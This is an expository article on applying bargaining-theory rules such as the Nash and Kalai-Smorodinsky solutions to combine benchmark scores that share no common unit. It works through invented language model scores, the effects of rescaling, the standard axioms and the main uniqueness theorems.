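# Using bargaining theory to combine objectives that share no scale, with language model benchmarks as the example

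## Scores without a common unit, and how bargaining theory models them

Bargaining theory is a branch of game theory that studies which agreement people would, or should, reach when they could all gain from agreeing but prefer different agreements. Its standard model dates from 1950. Machine learning researchers have since applied that model to a problem that doesn't involve people, which is how to choose one option when several objectives matter but have no common unit. An objective is anything one wants to make as good as possible, such as accuracy for one group of patients, running cost, or the score on a particular test. Language models are a convenient example because each has many test scores and readers want to know which model is best.

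Those tests are benchmarks, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) break into four parts in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*: a problem that defines what the model has to predict, a standard dataset with a training part and an evaluation part, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The model has to name each digit, and its score is the share it gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so MNIST no longer separates good models from better ones. Evaluators often report a single accuracy figure for language models too. NIST, the US standards agency, describes this figure in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* as the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items.

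A score of that kind is already an average. For MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a model's mean accuracy over roughly 16,000 questions. Averaging within one benchmark has an obvious unit, the question. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, describe evaluation on several tasks as two stages: each task gives the model a score, and then an aggregation rule turns the list of scores into one number. The first stage provides no such unit for combining the scores in the second.

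People want a single score mostly because they have to choose a model. In *COPA*, Javaloy, Vergari and Valera (2025) imagine a user of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, who wants a reasonably good model without a large carbon footprint. The leaderboard offers 2,148 models and seven objectives: six benchmarks and the CO2 emissions from running the model. In any pair drawn from 487 of those models, each model is better than the other on at least one objective. Hardly anyone will read 487 rows, so organisations publish summaries. Artificial Analysis, in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, combines nine evaluations into one figure, the Intelligence Index, which it calls a "helpful synthesis". The research group Epoch AI puts 41 benchmarks on a single capability scale, partly so that old and new models stay comparable after the top scores on individual benchmarks stop rising.

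### What the plain average assumes

Sometimes the lack of a common unit is obvious. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives progress on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, in percentage points, and the best models gained 30 in a year. It gives results from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between two models' answers, in Elo points, the rating unit used in chess. The top four companies were within 25 Elo points of each other, and on the chess formula a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the comparisons. Adding the 30 percentage points to the 25 Elo points would give a number with no meaningful unit.

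Giving scores the same range makes the lack of a common unit harder to see but does not fix it. For example, three invented benchmarks, Quiz, Code and Maths, each have a maximum score of 100. Quiz is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing earns 25. Code and Maths require worked answers, so guessing earns 0.

| Model | Quiz | Code | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 70 | 10 | 55.0 |
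| B | 75 | 50 | 20 | 48.3 |
| C | 65 | 40 | 28 | 44.3 |
| D | 81 | 66 | 14 | 53.7 |

A has the highest average, but ranking by the average treats one point on any benchmark as worth exactly one point on any other. A leads C by 20 points on Quiz and 30 on Code, while C leads A by 18 on Maths, so A's combined lead of 50 outweighs C's lead of 18. A reader might find 18 points on a very hard maths test more impressive, but a plain average can't reflect that judgement.

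If the Maths examiners mark out of 500 instead, every Maths score becomes five times as large, although no model has changed an answer. C then comes first, and the whole order reverses. If the examiners mark out of 250, D wins.

| Maths marks available | A | B | C | D | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.0 | 48.3 | 44.3 | 53.7 | A |
| 250 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 60.7 | D |
| 500 | 68.3 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 72.3 | C |

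Multiplying the Maths scores by $k$ gives totals of $155+10k$ for A, $125+20k$ for B, $105+28k$ for C and $147+14k$ for D. A leads when $k$ is below 2, D leads between 2 and 3, C leads above 3, and B never leads. Adding a constant to every Maths score raises all four averages equally, so the ranking depends on the size of the Maths unit but not on where its zero is.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) combines six benchmarks for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools). Five use a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper divides scores on the sixth, AgentSkillOS, by 100 before combining them. Without that step, one point out of 100 on AgentSkillOS would count as much as a perfect score on another benchmark. The division is sensible, but it only makes the ranges match. Four of the benchmarks record success or failure and two give partial credit, so an average of 0.5 can mean that half the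 tasks were finished or that every task was half finished.

*skLEP* (2025), a benchmark for understanding Slovak, calls it "a strong assumption" that score differences carry equal weight across tasks. It reports the average along with relative error reduction, which is the share of a reference model's errors that a new model removes.

The choice of scale can matter a lot on real data, judging by a comparison that Javaloy and colleagues ran on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They tried two ways of combining average score and CO2 emissions, giving the two objectives equal importance both times. A plain weighted sum selected a model in the top 1% for score but only the top 87% for emissions. Normalising the objectives by their maxima before adding them selected a model based on the old GPT-2, in the top 0.05% for emissions but only the top 91% for score.

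### Score vectors, gains and ceilings

Describing what a better rule would have to do requires some vocabulary. A model's *score vector* lists its scores on all objectives, so A's is (85, 70, 10). The *feasible set* contains all the available score vectors, of which there are four here. A score vector is *Pareto-optimal* when no available alternative scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. All four models are Pareto-optimal because their order on Maths is the exact reverse of their order on Quiz and Code. A fifth model with (74, 50, 19) would not be, since B matches it on Code and beats it on the other two. Removing such a model is uncontroversial because it requires no exchange rate between objectives. For the same reason, it doesn't help the user choose among the other four, where a higher Maths score comes with lower Quiz and Code scores.

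Voting is one way past that point. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats datasets as voters and models as candidates. The models rank A, D, B, C on both Quiz and Code, and C, B, D, A on Maths, so A wins each of its pairwise votes two to one. Marking Maths out of 500 cannot change this result, because a vote uses only the order of the scores. But a vote also ignores the sizes of the differences, so A would still win if its leads over D on Quiz and Code were a tenth of a point.

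Bargaining theory keeps the sizes but counts them from reference points. The *baseline* is the score from which gains count, and bargaining theory calls the vector of baselines the *disagreement point*. Random guessing is a natural candidate, which gives (25, 0, 0). A *gain* is the score minus the baseline. The *ceiling* is the best score that counts as attainable on one objective taken alone. If that means the best score on the list, the ceilings are (85, 70, 28), and this vector is the *ideal point*. No single model reaches it. *Relative improvement* is the gain divided by the distance from baseline to ceiling:

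$$\text{relative improvement} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

| Model | Gains (Quiz, Code, Maths) | Relative improvements |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 70, 10 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.36 |
| B | 50, 50, 20 | 0.83, 0.71, 0.71 |
| C | 40, 40, 28 | 0.67, 0.57, 1.00 |
| D | 56, 66, 14 | 0.93, 0.94, 0.50 |

These fractions depend on the reference points. With a perfect 100 as the Maths ceiling, A's relative improvement there drops from 0.36 to 0.10.

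Relative improvements do not depend on the number of marks on the paper, as long as the baseline and the ceiling are rescaled with the scores. Marking out of 500 is an *affine rescaling*: it multiplies a score by a positive constant and adds a constant (here zero), as in changing Celsius to Fahrenheit. A's Maths score becomes 50 out of an attainable 140, which is still 0.36. Another affine rescaling is the usual correction for guessing on Quiz, which subtracts 25 and multiplies by 4/3 so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect paper still earns 100.

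A *monotone re-expression* is a looser change that keeps the order of the scores but may alter the relative size of the differences between them. Taking the square root of each Maths score keeps the four models in the same order but raises B's relative improvement on Maths from 0.71 to 0.85. Converting Elo ratings into win rates against a fixed opponent is also a monotone re-expression, and Elo ratings and win rates are both reasonable ways to report the same votes.

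### Nash's bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. He described each person's preferences by a utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the person likes more. The numbers come from choices between gambles, such as a half chance of a Buick and a half chance of a Cadillac. These choices don't determine a unique utility, because if $u$ describes someone's preferences, then so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$. This affine rescaling can be done separately for each person, so one unit of one person's utility has no fixed value in units of the other's. Quiz and Maths scores lack a common unit in much the same way, which is the main reason to think the theory might help with them.

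Nash then set both utilities to zero at the outcome in which the two people do not cooperate. This fixes the zero points but leaves the units arbitrary. Every available outcome becomes a point on a graph with one person's utility on each axis. The bargaining problem consists of this set of points and the no-cooperation point, and a solution is a rule that picks one point from the set. Nash listed conditions for such a rule and proved that only maximising the product of the two gains meets them.

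His example has Bill and Jack bartering without money. In the solution, Bill hands over a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 to him and 9 to Jack, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 20 to him and 4 to Jack. Bill gains 12, Jack gains 5, and the product is 60. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same deal wins. After that rescaling, a rule that maximised the *sum* of gains would give Jack everything except possibly the pen, and Bill would do better to refuse, which is the same scale problem as with the Maths paper out of 500.

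Applying the bargaining model to machine learning means replacing the people who bargain. *The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (2019) replaced them with objectives in the search for good settings when each trial uses a lot of resources. Part of the appeal was that a bargaining rule returns one compromise, so the engineer does not have to map out all the Pareto-optimal ones. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, set out the full correspondence between bargaining and machine learning for group fairness, where a single predictor serves several groups of people. The right-hand column below extends it to choosing a language model.

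| Bargaining theory | Group fairness, after Han and colleagues | Choosing a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Group of people | Objective, such as one benchmark |
| Utility | Minus the predictor's expected loss on that group | Score |
| Possible agreement | Predictor | Model |
| Feasible set | Results of all predictors in a given class | Score vectors of the models on the list |
| Disagreement point | Result of a simple default predictor | Baselines, such as guessing |
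| Ideal point | Best result for each group taken alone | Ceilings |

Han and colleagues propose treating language model evaluation this way in the same paper, but only very briefly. Early on, they remark that the groups could just as well be evaluation metrics. In the closing discussion, they suggest applications where objectives are "heterogeneous and not directly comparable", and give language model evaluation across diverse benchmarks as an example. They do not name any benchmarks, propose a baseline for them or rank any language models.

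### Where the analogy is loose

Unlike negotiators, benchmarks have no preferences and cannot reject an agreement. This difference matters most for the disagreement point. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs every player's consent, but any one player can bring about disagreement alone. A negotiator therefore never has to accept less than the disagreement outcome. If a model scores 20 on Quiz, below the 25 that guessing earns, the benchmark cannot reject that result. An analyst chose the baseline, and any reason for refusing to go below it has to come from the people who will use the model.

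The same survey distinguishes two readings of a bargaining rule. On the first, which Kıbrıs attributes to Nash, the rule describes what negotiators will agree on. On the second, it prescribes a compromise, as an arbitrator would. Only the second reading makes sense for benchmarks, so the axioms, or conditions on a rule, serve as requirements rather than predictions of behaviour. Some axioms are still easy to justify. Rational bargainers would not settle for a deal when another is better for both, and a user has no reason to choose a model when another is better on every benchmark. The symmetry axiom is harder to justify. Nash based it on equal bargaining skill, but benchmarks have no bargaining skill. Imposing symmetry on them means deciding that they matter equally, and that decision needs a different justification.

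Scores also carry less information than utilities. A utility scale comes from one person's choices between gambles, so the ratio between two differences on it is meaningful. A Maths score counts correct answers, and it is unclear whether the step from 10 to 20 is worth as much as the step from 20 to 30. Nash designed his theory so that affine rescaling would not change the result, but other monotone transformations can change it. He also assumed that the bargainers can toss a coin between two agreements, which makes all the points between them available, whereas a list of four finished models doesn't include those intermediate points.

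Finally, a bargaining rule uses only the numbers. In Nash's model, two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point are the same problem, however different they are physically, and Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this. The objection is easy to see with benchmarks. If the same numbers in the Maths column were instead scores on a test of refusing dangerous requests, with the same baseline and ceiling, every rule of this kind would still select the same model.

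## The main bargaining rules and the axioms that separate them

Nash's product is one of several rules that take a feasible set and its reference points and return a compromise. With guessing as the baseline and the best listed scores as ceilings, each of the four invented models comes first under at least one of the best-known rules. The formulas are short, so the hard part is deciding which properties a rule should have.

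### Formulas and geometry

Write $x_i$ for an option's score on objective $i$, $d_i$ for the baseline, $a_i$ for the ceiling and $m$ for the number of objectives. The Nash rule chooses the option with the largest

$$\prod_{i=1}^{m}(x_i-d_i)$$

among options that are nowhere below the baseline. Without that restriction, two negative gains would multiply to a positive number. With two objectives, all the points with a given product lie on a hyperbola, and the rule picks the point where the highest such hyperbola touches the feasible set. The product trades gains off in proportions. Moving from D to B multiplies the Quiz gain by 0.89, the Code gain by 0.76 and the Maths gain by 1.43. Together these factors come to 0.97, so B's product is about 3% lower than D's.

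Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, gave axioms for a different rule, which Raiffa had put forward in 1953. It maximises the smallest relative improvement:

$$\min_i \frac{x_i-d_i}{a_i-d_i}$$

On a graph, the solution is the point where a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point leaves the feasible set. At that point, every objective achieves the same fraction of its possible gain, measured from its disagreement value to its ideal value.

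The egalitarian rule maximises the smallest gain, $\min_i (x_i-d_i)$. Its line also starts at the disagreement point but rises at 45 degrees, so every objective gains the same number of points. When all the baselines are zero, it maximises the lowest raw score, $\min_i x_i$, a rule that Han and colleagues call Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. The equal-loss rule minimises the largest shortfall from the ideal point, $\max_i (a_i-x_i)$. Its line runs down from that point at 45 degrees until it meets the feasible set.

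In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over the tariff $t$, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on EU goods. Both get a payoff of 0 if the talks fail. The table gives the tariff under each rule for three pairs of payoffs. Kıbrıs works out every column except equal loss.

| EU payoff, candidate payoff | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Equal loss |
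|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-t$, $t$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $2(1-t)$, $t$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| $1-t$, $\sqrt{t}$ | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The second row differs from the first only in the unit of the EU's payoff. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky tariffs do not change. The egalitarian tariff rises because the EU now needs a smaller concession to gain a given number of points. The equal-loss tariff falls because the EU now loses twice as many points with each concession it makes. In the third row the candidate's payoff curve bends, which in Nash's theory means the candidate is more averse to risk. This changes the tariff under all four rules, and Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky now give different tariffs.

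There is also a weighted version of the Nash rule, which maximises

$$\prod_{i=1}^{m}(x_i-d_i)^{p_i}, \qquad p_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i p_i=1.$$

Anbarci and Sun credit Harsanyi and Selten with proposing the asymmetric Nash solution in 1972 and Kalai with a much simpler axiomatic account of it in 1977. Its exponents represent bargaining power in negotiations and would represent importance for benchmarks.

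The next table applies all of these rules to the four models. The weighted row gives Maths an exponent of one half and the other two benchmarks a quarter each, which ranks the models in the same order as multiplying the square of the Maths gain by the other two gains. The last column shows the results with Maths marked out of 500.

| Rule and quantity compared | A | B | C | D | Choice | Choice with Maths out of 500 |
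|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 55.0 | 48.3 | 44.3 | 53.7 | A | C |
| Nash: product of gains | 42,000 | 50,000 | 44,800 | 51,744 | D | D |
| Weighted Nash: product with Maths gain squared, in thousands | 420 | 1,000 | 1,254 | 724 | C | C |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky: smallest relative improvement | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.50 | B | B |
| Egalitarian: smallest gain | 10 | 20 | 28 | 14 | C | D |
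| Lowest raw score | 10 | 20 | 28 | 14 | C | D |
| Equal loss: largest shortfall (lower is better) | 18 | 20 | 30 | 14 | D | C |

The egalitarian rule picks C because of how Maths is marked. Maths gains are small numbers on this paper, so Maths supplies the smallest gain for every model, and Quiz and Code have no influence. Equal loss has the opposite bias. Maths scores span only 18 points, so no model can fall far short there, and the rule prefers D to C because D's shortfall of 14 is smaller than C's shortfall of 30 on Code. Marking Maths out of 500 reverses both effects, and the two rules swap winners.

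The weighted row shows how to make Maths count for more under a rule that ignores units. Multiplying the Maths scores by a constant has no effect on the Nash choice, but giving Maths a larger exponent does. But doubling the Maths exponent relative to the others has the same effect as squaring the Maths gains and keeping the exponents equal, so a weight has a definite meaning only once the scale for measuring gains is fixed.

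A product of 51,744 is much harder to interpret than a smallest relative improvement of 0.71. Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018), in *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining*, repeat an older complaint that the Nash solution "lacks a straightforward interpretation" and offer one. A mediator has to propose a deal to two parties without knowing the least that each would accept. If the two minimums are independent, the chance that both parties accept is the product of their separate chances, and the mediator should maximise that product.

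This reading carries over to benchmarks if the unknown thresholds belong to the user. Suppose a user needs a minimum score on each benchmark, and that each minimum is independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between the baseline and the ceiling. A model's relative improvement on Quiz is then the chance that it meets the user's minimum on Quiz. The chance that it meets all three minimums is 0.44 for D, 0.43 for B, 0.38 for C and 0.36 for A, which is the Nash order. If the minimums rise and fall together, so that a user who is demanding on Quiz is equally demanding on Code and Maths, the chance is the model's smallest relative improvement, and B has the highest, at 0.71. So on this reading the choice between D and B depends on how users' needs are correlated, which one could try to find out.

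### The same rules as scalarisations

Engineers who optimise several objectives usually combine them into a single number first, which they call scalarisation. The simplest version is the weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i x_i$, which has no reference point. Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, describe summing as a go-to strategy, but warn that the weights become more arbitrary and their effects harder to understand as the number of objectives grows.

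Another standard choice is the weighted Chebyshev distance to the ideal point, $\max_i w_i(a_i-x_i)$, which one tries to make small. With equal weights this is the equal-loss rule. With $w_i = 1/(a_i-d_i)$ it is the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, because

$$\frac{a_i-x_i}{a_i-d_i} = 1-\frac{x_i-d_i}{a_i-d_i},$$

so making the largest normalised shortfall small is the same as making the smallest relative improvement large. Binois and colleagues note a close relative in Wierzbicki's reference point method, which scores each objective between a level one would accept and a level one hopes for. In their account, an important difference is that Kalai-Smorodinsky comes with axioms. The computation is much the same, and bargaining theory mainly adds a reason for choosing particular weights.

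The rules differ in which reference points they need. The Nash and egalitarian rules need only a baseline, equal loss needs only a ceiling, and Kalai-Smorodinsky needs both. They also differ in how much the worst objective dominates, and two families of rules make this adjustable. Yu's 1973 family minimises $\left(\sum_i |a_i-x_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$. At the lowest value, $p=1$, this is the total shortfall, which gives the same choice as the plain average. It picks A, which falls short by 18 points in total, over D, which falls short by 22. At $p=2$ it is straight-line distance and picks D, at 15.1 against 18 for A. As $p$ grows without limit, the rule approaches equal loss, which also picks D.

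The other family, due to Sobel, connects Nash with Kalai-Smorodinsky. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, gives it for two players. Extended to $m$ objectives, with $r_i$ for relative improvement, it maximises

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i r_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad q \le 1.$$

This is the average relative improvement at $q=1$, and it becomes the Nash rule as $q$ approaches 0 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule as $q$ goes to minus infinity. Among the four models, D wins from $q=1$ down to about $-0.3$, and B wins below that. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules are thus limiting cases of one formula, in which $q$ controls how far a high relative improvement on one benchmark can make up for a low one on another.

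### The axioms

An axiom is a condition that relates a rule's choices across different problems or rules out certain choices in a single problem. In the table below, $F(S,d)$ is the score vector that the rule selects from feasible set $S$ with disagreement point $d$, and $F_i$ is that vector's score on objective $i$. $T \subseteq S$ means that every option in $T$ is also in $S$.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
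|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No available option matches the choice everywhere and beats it somewhere | No $y \in S$ has $y \ge F(S,d)$ and $y \ne F(S,d)$ |
| Symmetry | If the objectives are interchangeable in the problem, they all get the same score | If $\pi(S)=S$ and $\pi(d)=d$ for every permutation $\pi$, then $F_1=\dots=F_m$ |
| Affine invariance | New units or zero points convert the chosen scores and change nothing else | $F(\lambda(S),\lambda(d))=\lambda(F(S,d))$, where $\lambda_i(x_i)=c_ix_i+b_i$ and $c_i>0$ |
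| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing options other than the chosen one does not change the choice | If $T\subseteq S$ and $F(S,d)\in T$, then $F(T,d)=F(S,d)$ |
| Individual monotonicity | Adding options without moving the other objectives' ceilings never lowers objective $i$ | If $S\subseteq T$ and $a_j(S,d)=a_j(T,d)$ for all $j\ne i$, then $F_i(S,d)\le F_i(T,d)$ |
| Strong monotonicity | Adding options never lowers any objective | If $S\subseteq T$, then $F(S,d)\le F(T,d)$ |

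Two weaker conditions come up often. Weak Pareto optimality rules out a choice only when some alternative is better on *every* objective. Translation invariance covers changes of zero point but not of unit.

Independence is the most disputed axiom. In a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), symmetry and Pareto optimality give (½, ½). Removing every option that gives the second player more than ½ leaves (½, ½) available, so independence requires the same choice. The Kalai-Smorodinsky choice moves to (⅔, ⅓) because the second player's ceiling has halved. Rules that rank options by a fixed formula in scores and baselines satisfy independence, ties aside. Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal loss can fail it because their ceilings depend on which options are in the set.

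The Nash rule fails individual monotonicity. Suppose two benchmarks each have a baseline of 0 and a ceiling of 100, and developers can reach (100, 0), (0, 100), (75, 75) and every mixture of these. The Nash choice is (75, 75). A new technique then makes (100, 70) available, along with its mixtures with the other options. For every score on the first benchmark, the best attainable score on the second is now at least as high as before. Yet the Nash choice moves to (100, 70), so the second score falls by five points. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, both scores rise from 75 to about 77.

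Kalai-Smorodinsky fails strong monotonicity. From a square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), it picks (1, 1). Adding the option (2, 0) and its mixtures with the existing options doubles the first objective's maximum and moves the choice to (1⅓, ⅔), so the second objective falls even though no option was removed. The equal-loss rule moves further, to (1½, ½), while the egalitarian rule stays at (1, 1).

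For two objectives with all mixtures available, the full picture is as follows.

| Rule | Pareto optimality | Symmetry | Affine invariance | Independence | Individual monotonicity | Strong monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Weighted Nash, unequal weights | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
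| Egalitarian | weak | yes | translation only | yes | yes | yes |
| Lowest raw score | weak | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal loss | yes | yes | translation only | no | yes | no |
| Plain sum, ties aside | yes | yes | translation only | yes | no | no |

One entry conflicts with the fair-learning paper by Han and colleagues, who write that methods based on regret (their term for the shortfall in equal loss) lack individual monotonicity. Their claim looks wrong for two objectives under the definition above. Suppose both shortfalls were $l$ at the old choice, and objective $i$'s ceiling rises by $\delta$. The old choice is still available, and its largest shortfall is now $l+\delta$. The new choice therefore falls short of $i$'s new ceiling by at most $l+\delta$, so objective $i$ gets at least its old score.

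### The uniqueness theorems

The axioms are attractive mainly because a few of them together can determine a single rule. Nash proved this for Pareto optimality, symmetry, affine invariance and independence. The proof for two players is short enough to follow in full.

The Nash point is the point in the feasible set with the largest product of gains. Affine invariance allows a change of scale that puts the baseline at (0, 0) and the Nash point at (1, 1), so the largest product is 1. No available point can have coordinates that sum to more than 2. If one did, its mixtures with (1, 1) would also be available, and those close to (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore lies on one side of the line $u_1+u_2=2$ and fits inside a large square that is symmetric about the diagonal and has one side on that line. In the square, symmetry requires equal coordinates and Pareto optimality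 requires the highest such point, which is (1, 1). The rescaled feasible set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) is also the choice from that set. Undoing the change of scale turns (1, 1) back into the Nash point.

The argument works only if models can be mixed. An equal mixture of D and B would have gains of 53, 58 and 17, and their product, 52,258, is higher than that of any model on the list. But no such model exists, which is one reason finite lists need separate treatment.

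The theorem extends to any number of players, and dropping symmetry gives exactly the weighted Nash rules. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that Pareto optimality is also unnecessary if the rule must leave every player strictly above the baseline. This is a weak requirement for a model that someone plans to use.

Replacing independence with individual monotonicity gives the 1975 theorem of Kalai and Smorodinsky for two players. Kıbrıs's version of the proof starts with a small set and enlarges it, whereas Nash's proof starts with a large set and shrinks it. Once the problem is rescaled to put the baseline at (0, 0) and the ideal point at (1, 1), the Kalai-Smorodinsky point $x$ lies on the diagonal. The small set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and $x$ is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality select $x$ from it. The full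 feasible set contains the small one and has the same ceiling for each player, so by individual monotonicity neither player can do worse than at $x$. No available option is better than $x$ for one player without being worse for the other, so the choice is $x$.

Kalai's 1977 theorem shows that the egalitarian rule is the only one that satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, translation invariance and strong monotonicity. For equal loss, *The Equal Loss Choice Function Revisited* credits Chun (1988) with the first complete axiomatic characterisation, since Yu had introduced distance-based rules without one. *Axiomatizations of the equal-loss and weighted equal-loss bargaining solutions* (2017) gives a two-player characterisation using Pareto optimality, symmetry, restricted monotonicity and concavity. Restricted monotonicity means that adding options makes no player worse off if every player's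 ceiling stays the same. Concavity means, roughly, that each player gets at least as much from the average of two problems as the average of what they get from each problem separately.

Herrero and Marco Gil (1992) point out in *A note on the equal-loss principle for bargaining problems* that equal loss can leave a player below the baseline, which is a defect in a rule for choosing models. Suppose two models have gains over the baseline of (10, −1) and (5, 1) on two benchmarks. The ceilings are gains of 10 and 1, so the first model's largest shortfall is 2 and the second's is 5. Equal loss picks the first model because its largest shortfall is smaller, even though it does worse than the baseline on the second benchmark.

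### Three or more objectives

The Kalai-Smorodinsky theorem covers only two players, but most model comparisons involve more than two benchmarks. Roth proved in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979) that with three or more players, no rule satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and restricted monotonicity together. The proof does not use affine invariance, so dropping that axiom would not avoid the impossibility.

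His counterexample starts with the baseline at (0, 0, 0) and a set of options made up of (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), the baseline and all their mixtures. The third objective doesn't conflict with the other two, so every Pareto-optimal option gives it 1. He then enlarges the set to include every vector whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most 2. The larger set is symmetric, so a symmetric and Pareto-optimal rule must choose (⅔, ⅔, ⅔). The ideal point is (1, 1, 1) for both sets, so restricted monotonicity requires that no objective lose when the set grows, but the third drops from 1 to ⅔.

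The line from the baseline to the ideal point also fails in Roth's smaller set. It leaves the set immediately, so the construction returns the baseline and nobody gains anything. Maximising the smallest relative improvement works better and gives (½, ½, 1), but it can produce ties between a good option and a worse one. For example, a fifth model with scores (75, 50, 21) would be better than B on Maths and no worse elsewhere, but the two would tie at 0.71 because Code is the new model's lowest relative improvement and B's joint lowest.

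Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, fixed this with a rule that compares the smallest relative improvements first, then the second smallest if those are equal, and so on. The new model beats B at the second step, 0.75 against 0.71. Imai proved that this is the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, affine invariance, and weakened forms of independence and individual monotonicity.

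Both weakenings are fairly natural. Independence now applies only when the smaller set has the same ideal point as the larger one. Individual monotonicity, as stated in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (Driesen, 2016), protects objective $i$ only when the new options don't change which combinations the *other* objectives can attain. Roth's enlarged set doesn't meet this condition, because it raises the highest combined total of the first two objectives from 1 to 2. In another paper, Driesen explains that the weakened property means no bargainer can gain by destroying their own utility. For benchmarks, this means that deleting options with high Maths scores never raises the Maths score of the chosen option, as long as the available combinations of Quiz and Code scores stay the same.

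Requiring only weak Pareto optimality also avoids Roth's theorem. *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) combines it with symmetry, restricted monotonicity and two further axioms that the paper calls classical and uncontroversial. The resulting rule gives each of $m$ players a $1/m$ share of their ceiling and then divides the remainder equally. A max-min version of it subtracts a third of the distance between baseline and ceiling from each gain, and picks C from the four models because C's smallest remaining gain is the largest. Plausible-looking axioms still lead to new rules fifty years after Kalai and Smorodinsky, so it is little evidence for a rule that some list of axioms singles it out. The individual axioms have to be convincing for the problem at hand.

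### Which axioms suit benchmarks

Nash defended independence by arguing that if two people would choose some bargain from a large set, they should also be willing to agree to consider only a smaller set that contains it. The usual objection, from Luce and Raiffa, is that a player's ceiling is what that player can aspire to, so someone whose ceiling has halved will plausibly settle for less. Driesen illustrates this with the triangle above. Neither argument applies to benchmarks, because they don't make agreements or have aspirations.

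A more practical argument for independence is that a model nobody would choose should not affect the recommendation. Suppose model E guesses on Quiz, solves nothing on Code and scores 56 on Maths. Its product of gains is zero, so D still wins under the Nash rule. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, E doubles the distance from baseline to ceiling on Maths. B's smallest relative improvement falls from 0.71 to 0.36, and C replaces it as the winner with 0.50. E may be evidence of what is attainable on Maths, which would make B's 20 less impressive. But that is a reason to base ceilings on good evidence, which the models on a list may not provide. If the analyst fixes the ceilings in advance, a model's smallest relative improvement no longer depends on its competitors, so Kalai-Smorodinsky also satisfies independence and conflicts much less with the Nash rule.

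Individual monotonicity seems much more compelling for people than for benchmarks. Han and colleagues object to the Nash rule because a richer class of predictors could leave some group of people worse off, and that group would have a real complaint. But in the two-benchmark example, the Nash choice moves from (75, 75) to (100, 70). Someone who wants a generally capable model may gladly give up 5 points on one benchmark to gain 25 on the other, and the loss wrongs no one. So this axiom is a weak reason to prefer Kalai-Smorodinsky when the objectives are benchmarks. A better reason is that the user needs adequate performance on all of them at once.

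Rachmilevitch considers compromise rules that give each player at least the smaller of their Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky payoffs. For the four models, those minimums are (75, 50, 14), which eliminates A and C but leaves both B and D.

Strong monotonicity is attractive, but under Kalai's theorem, requiring it leads to a rule that compares gains in raw points. Kıbrıs notes that the egalitarian rule treats payoffs as comparable between players. That might be acceptable for one test translated into several languages, where a point is the same question in each, but not for Quiz and Maths, as the swap between C and D showed.

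Affine invariance is the axiom most relevant to objectives without a common unit, but Nash's original justification for it does not apply to benchmark scores. Nash needed it because his utilities represent attitudes to risk, which do not determine a unit or zero point for the utilities. A Maths score does not represent an attitude to risk, and it has a natural unit and zero because it counts correct answers.

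Invariance can also discard information that matters. Bastianello and LiCalzi give the example of two risk-neutral people dividing a prize worth 1 euro to one and $x$ euros to the other. The Nash division is the same whether $x$ is 1 or 1,000. Likewise, under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, a benchmark on which the best model beats guessing by one point counts as much as one on which it beats guessing by 60, even though the one-point lead may be mostly noise.

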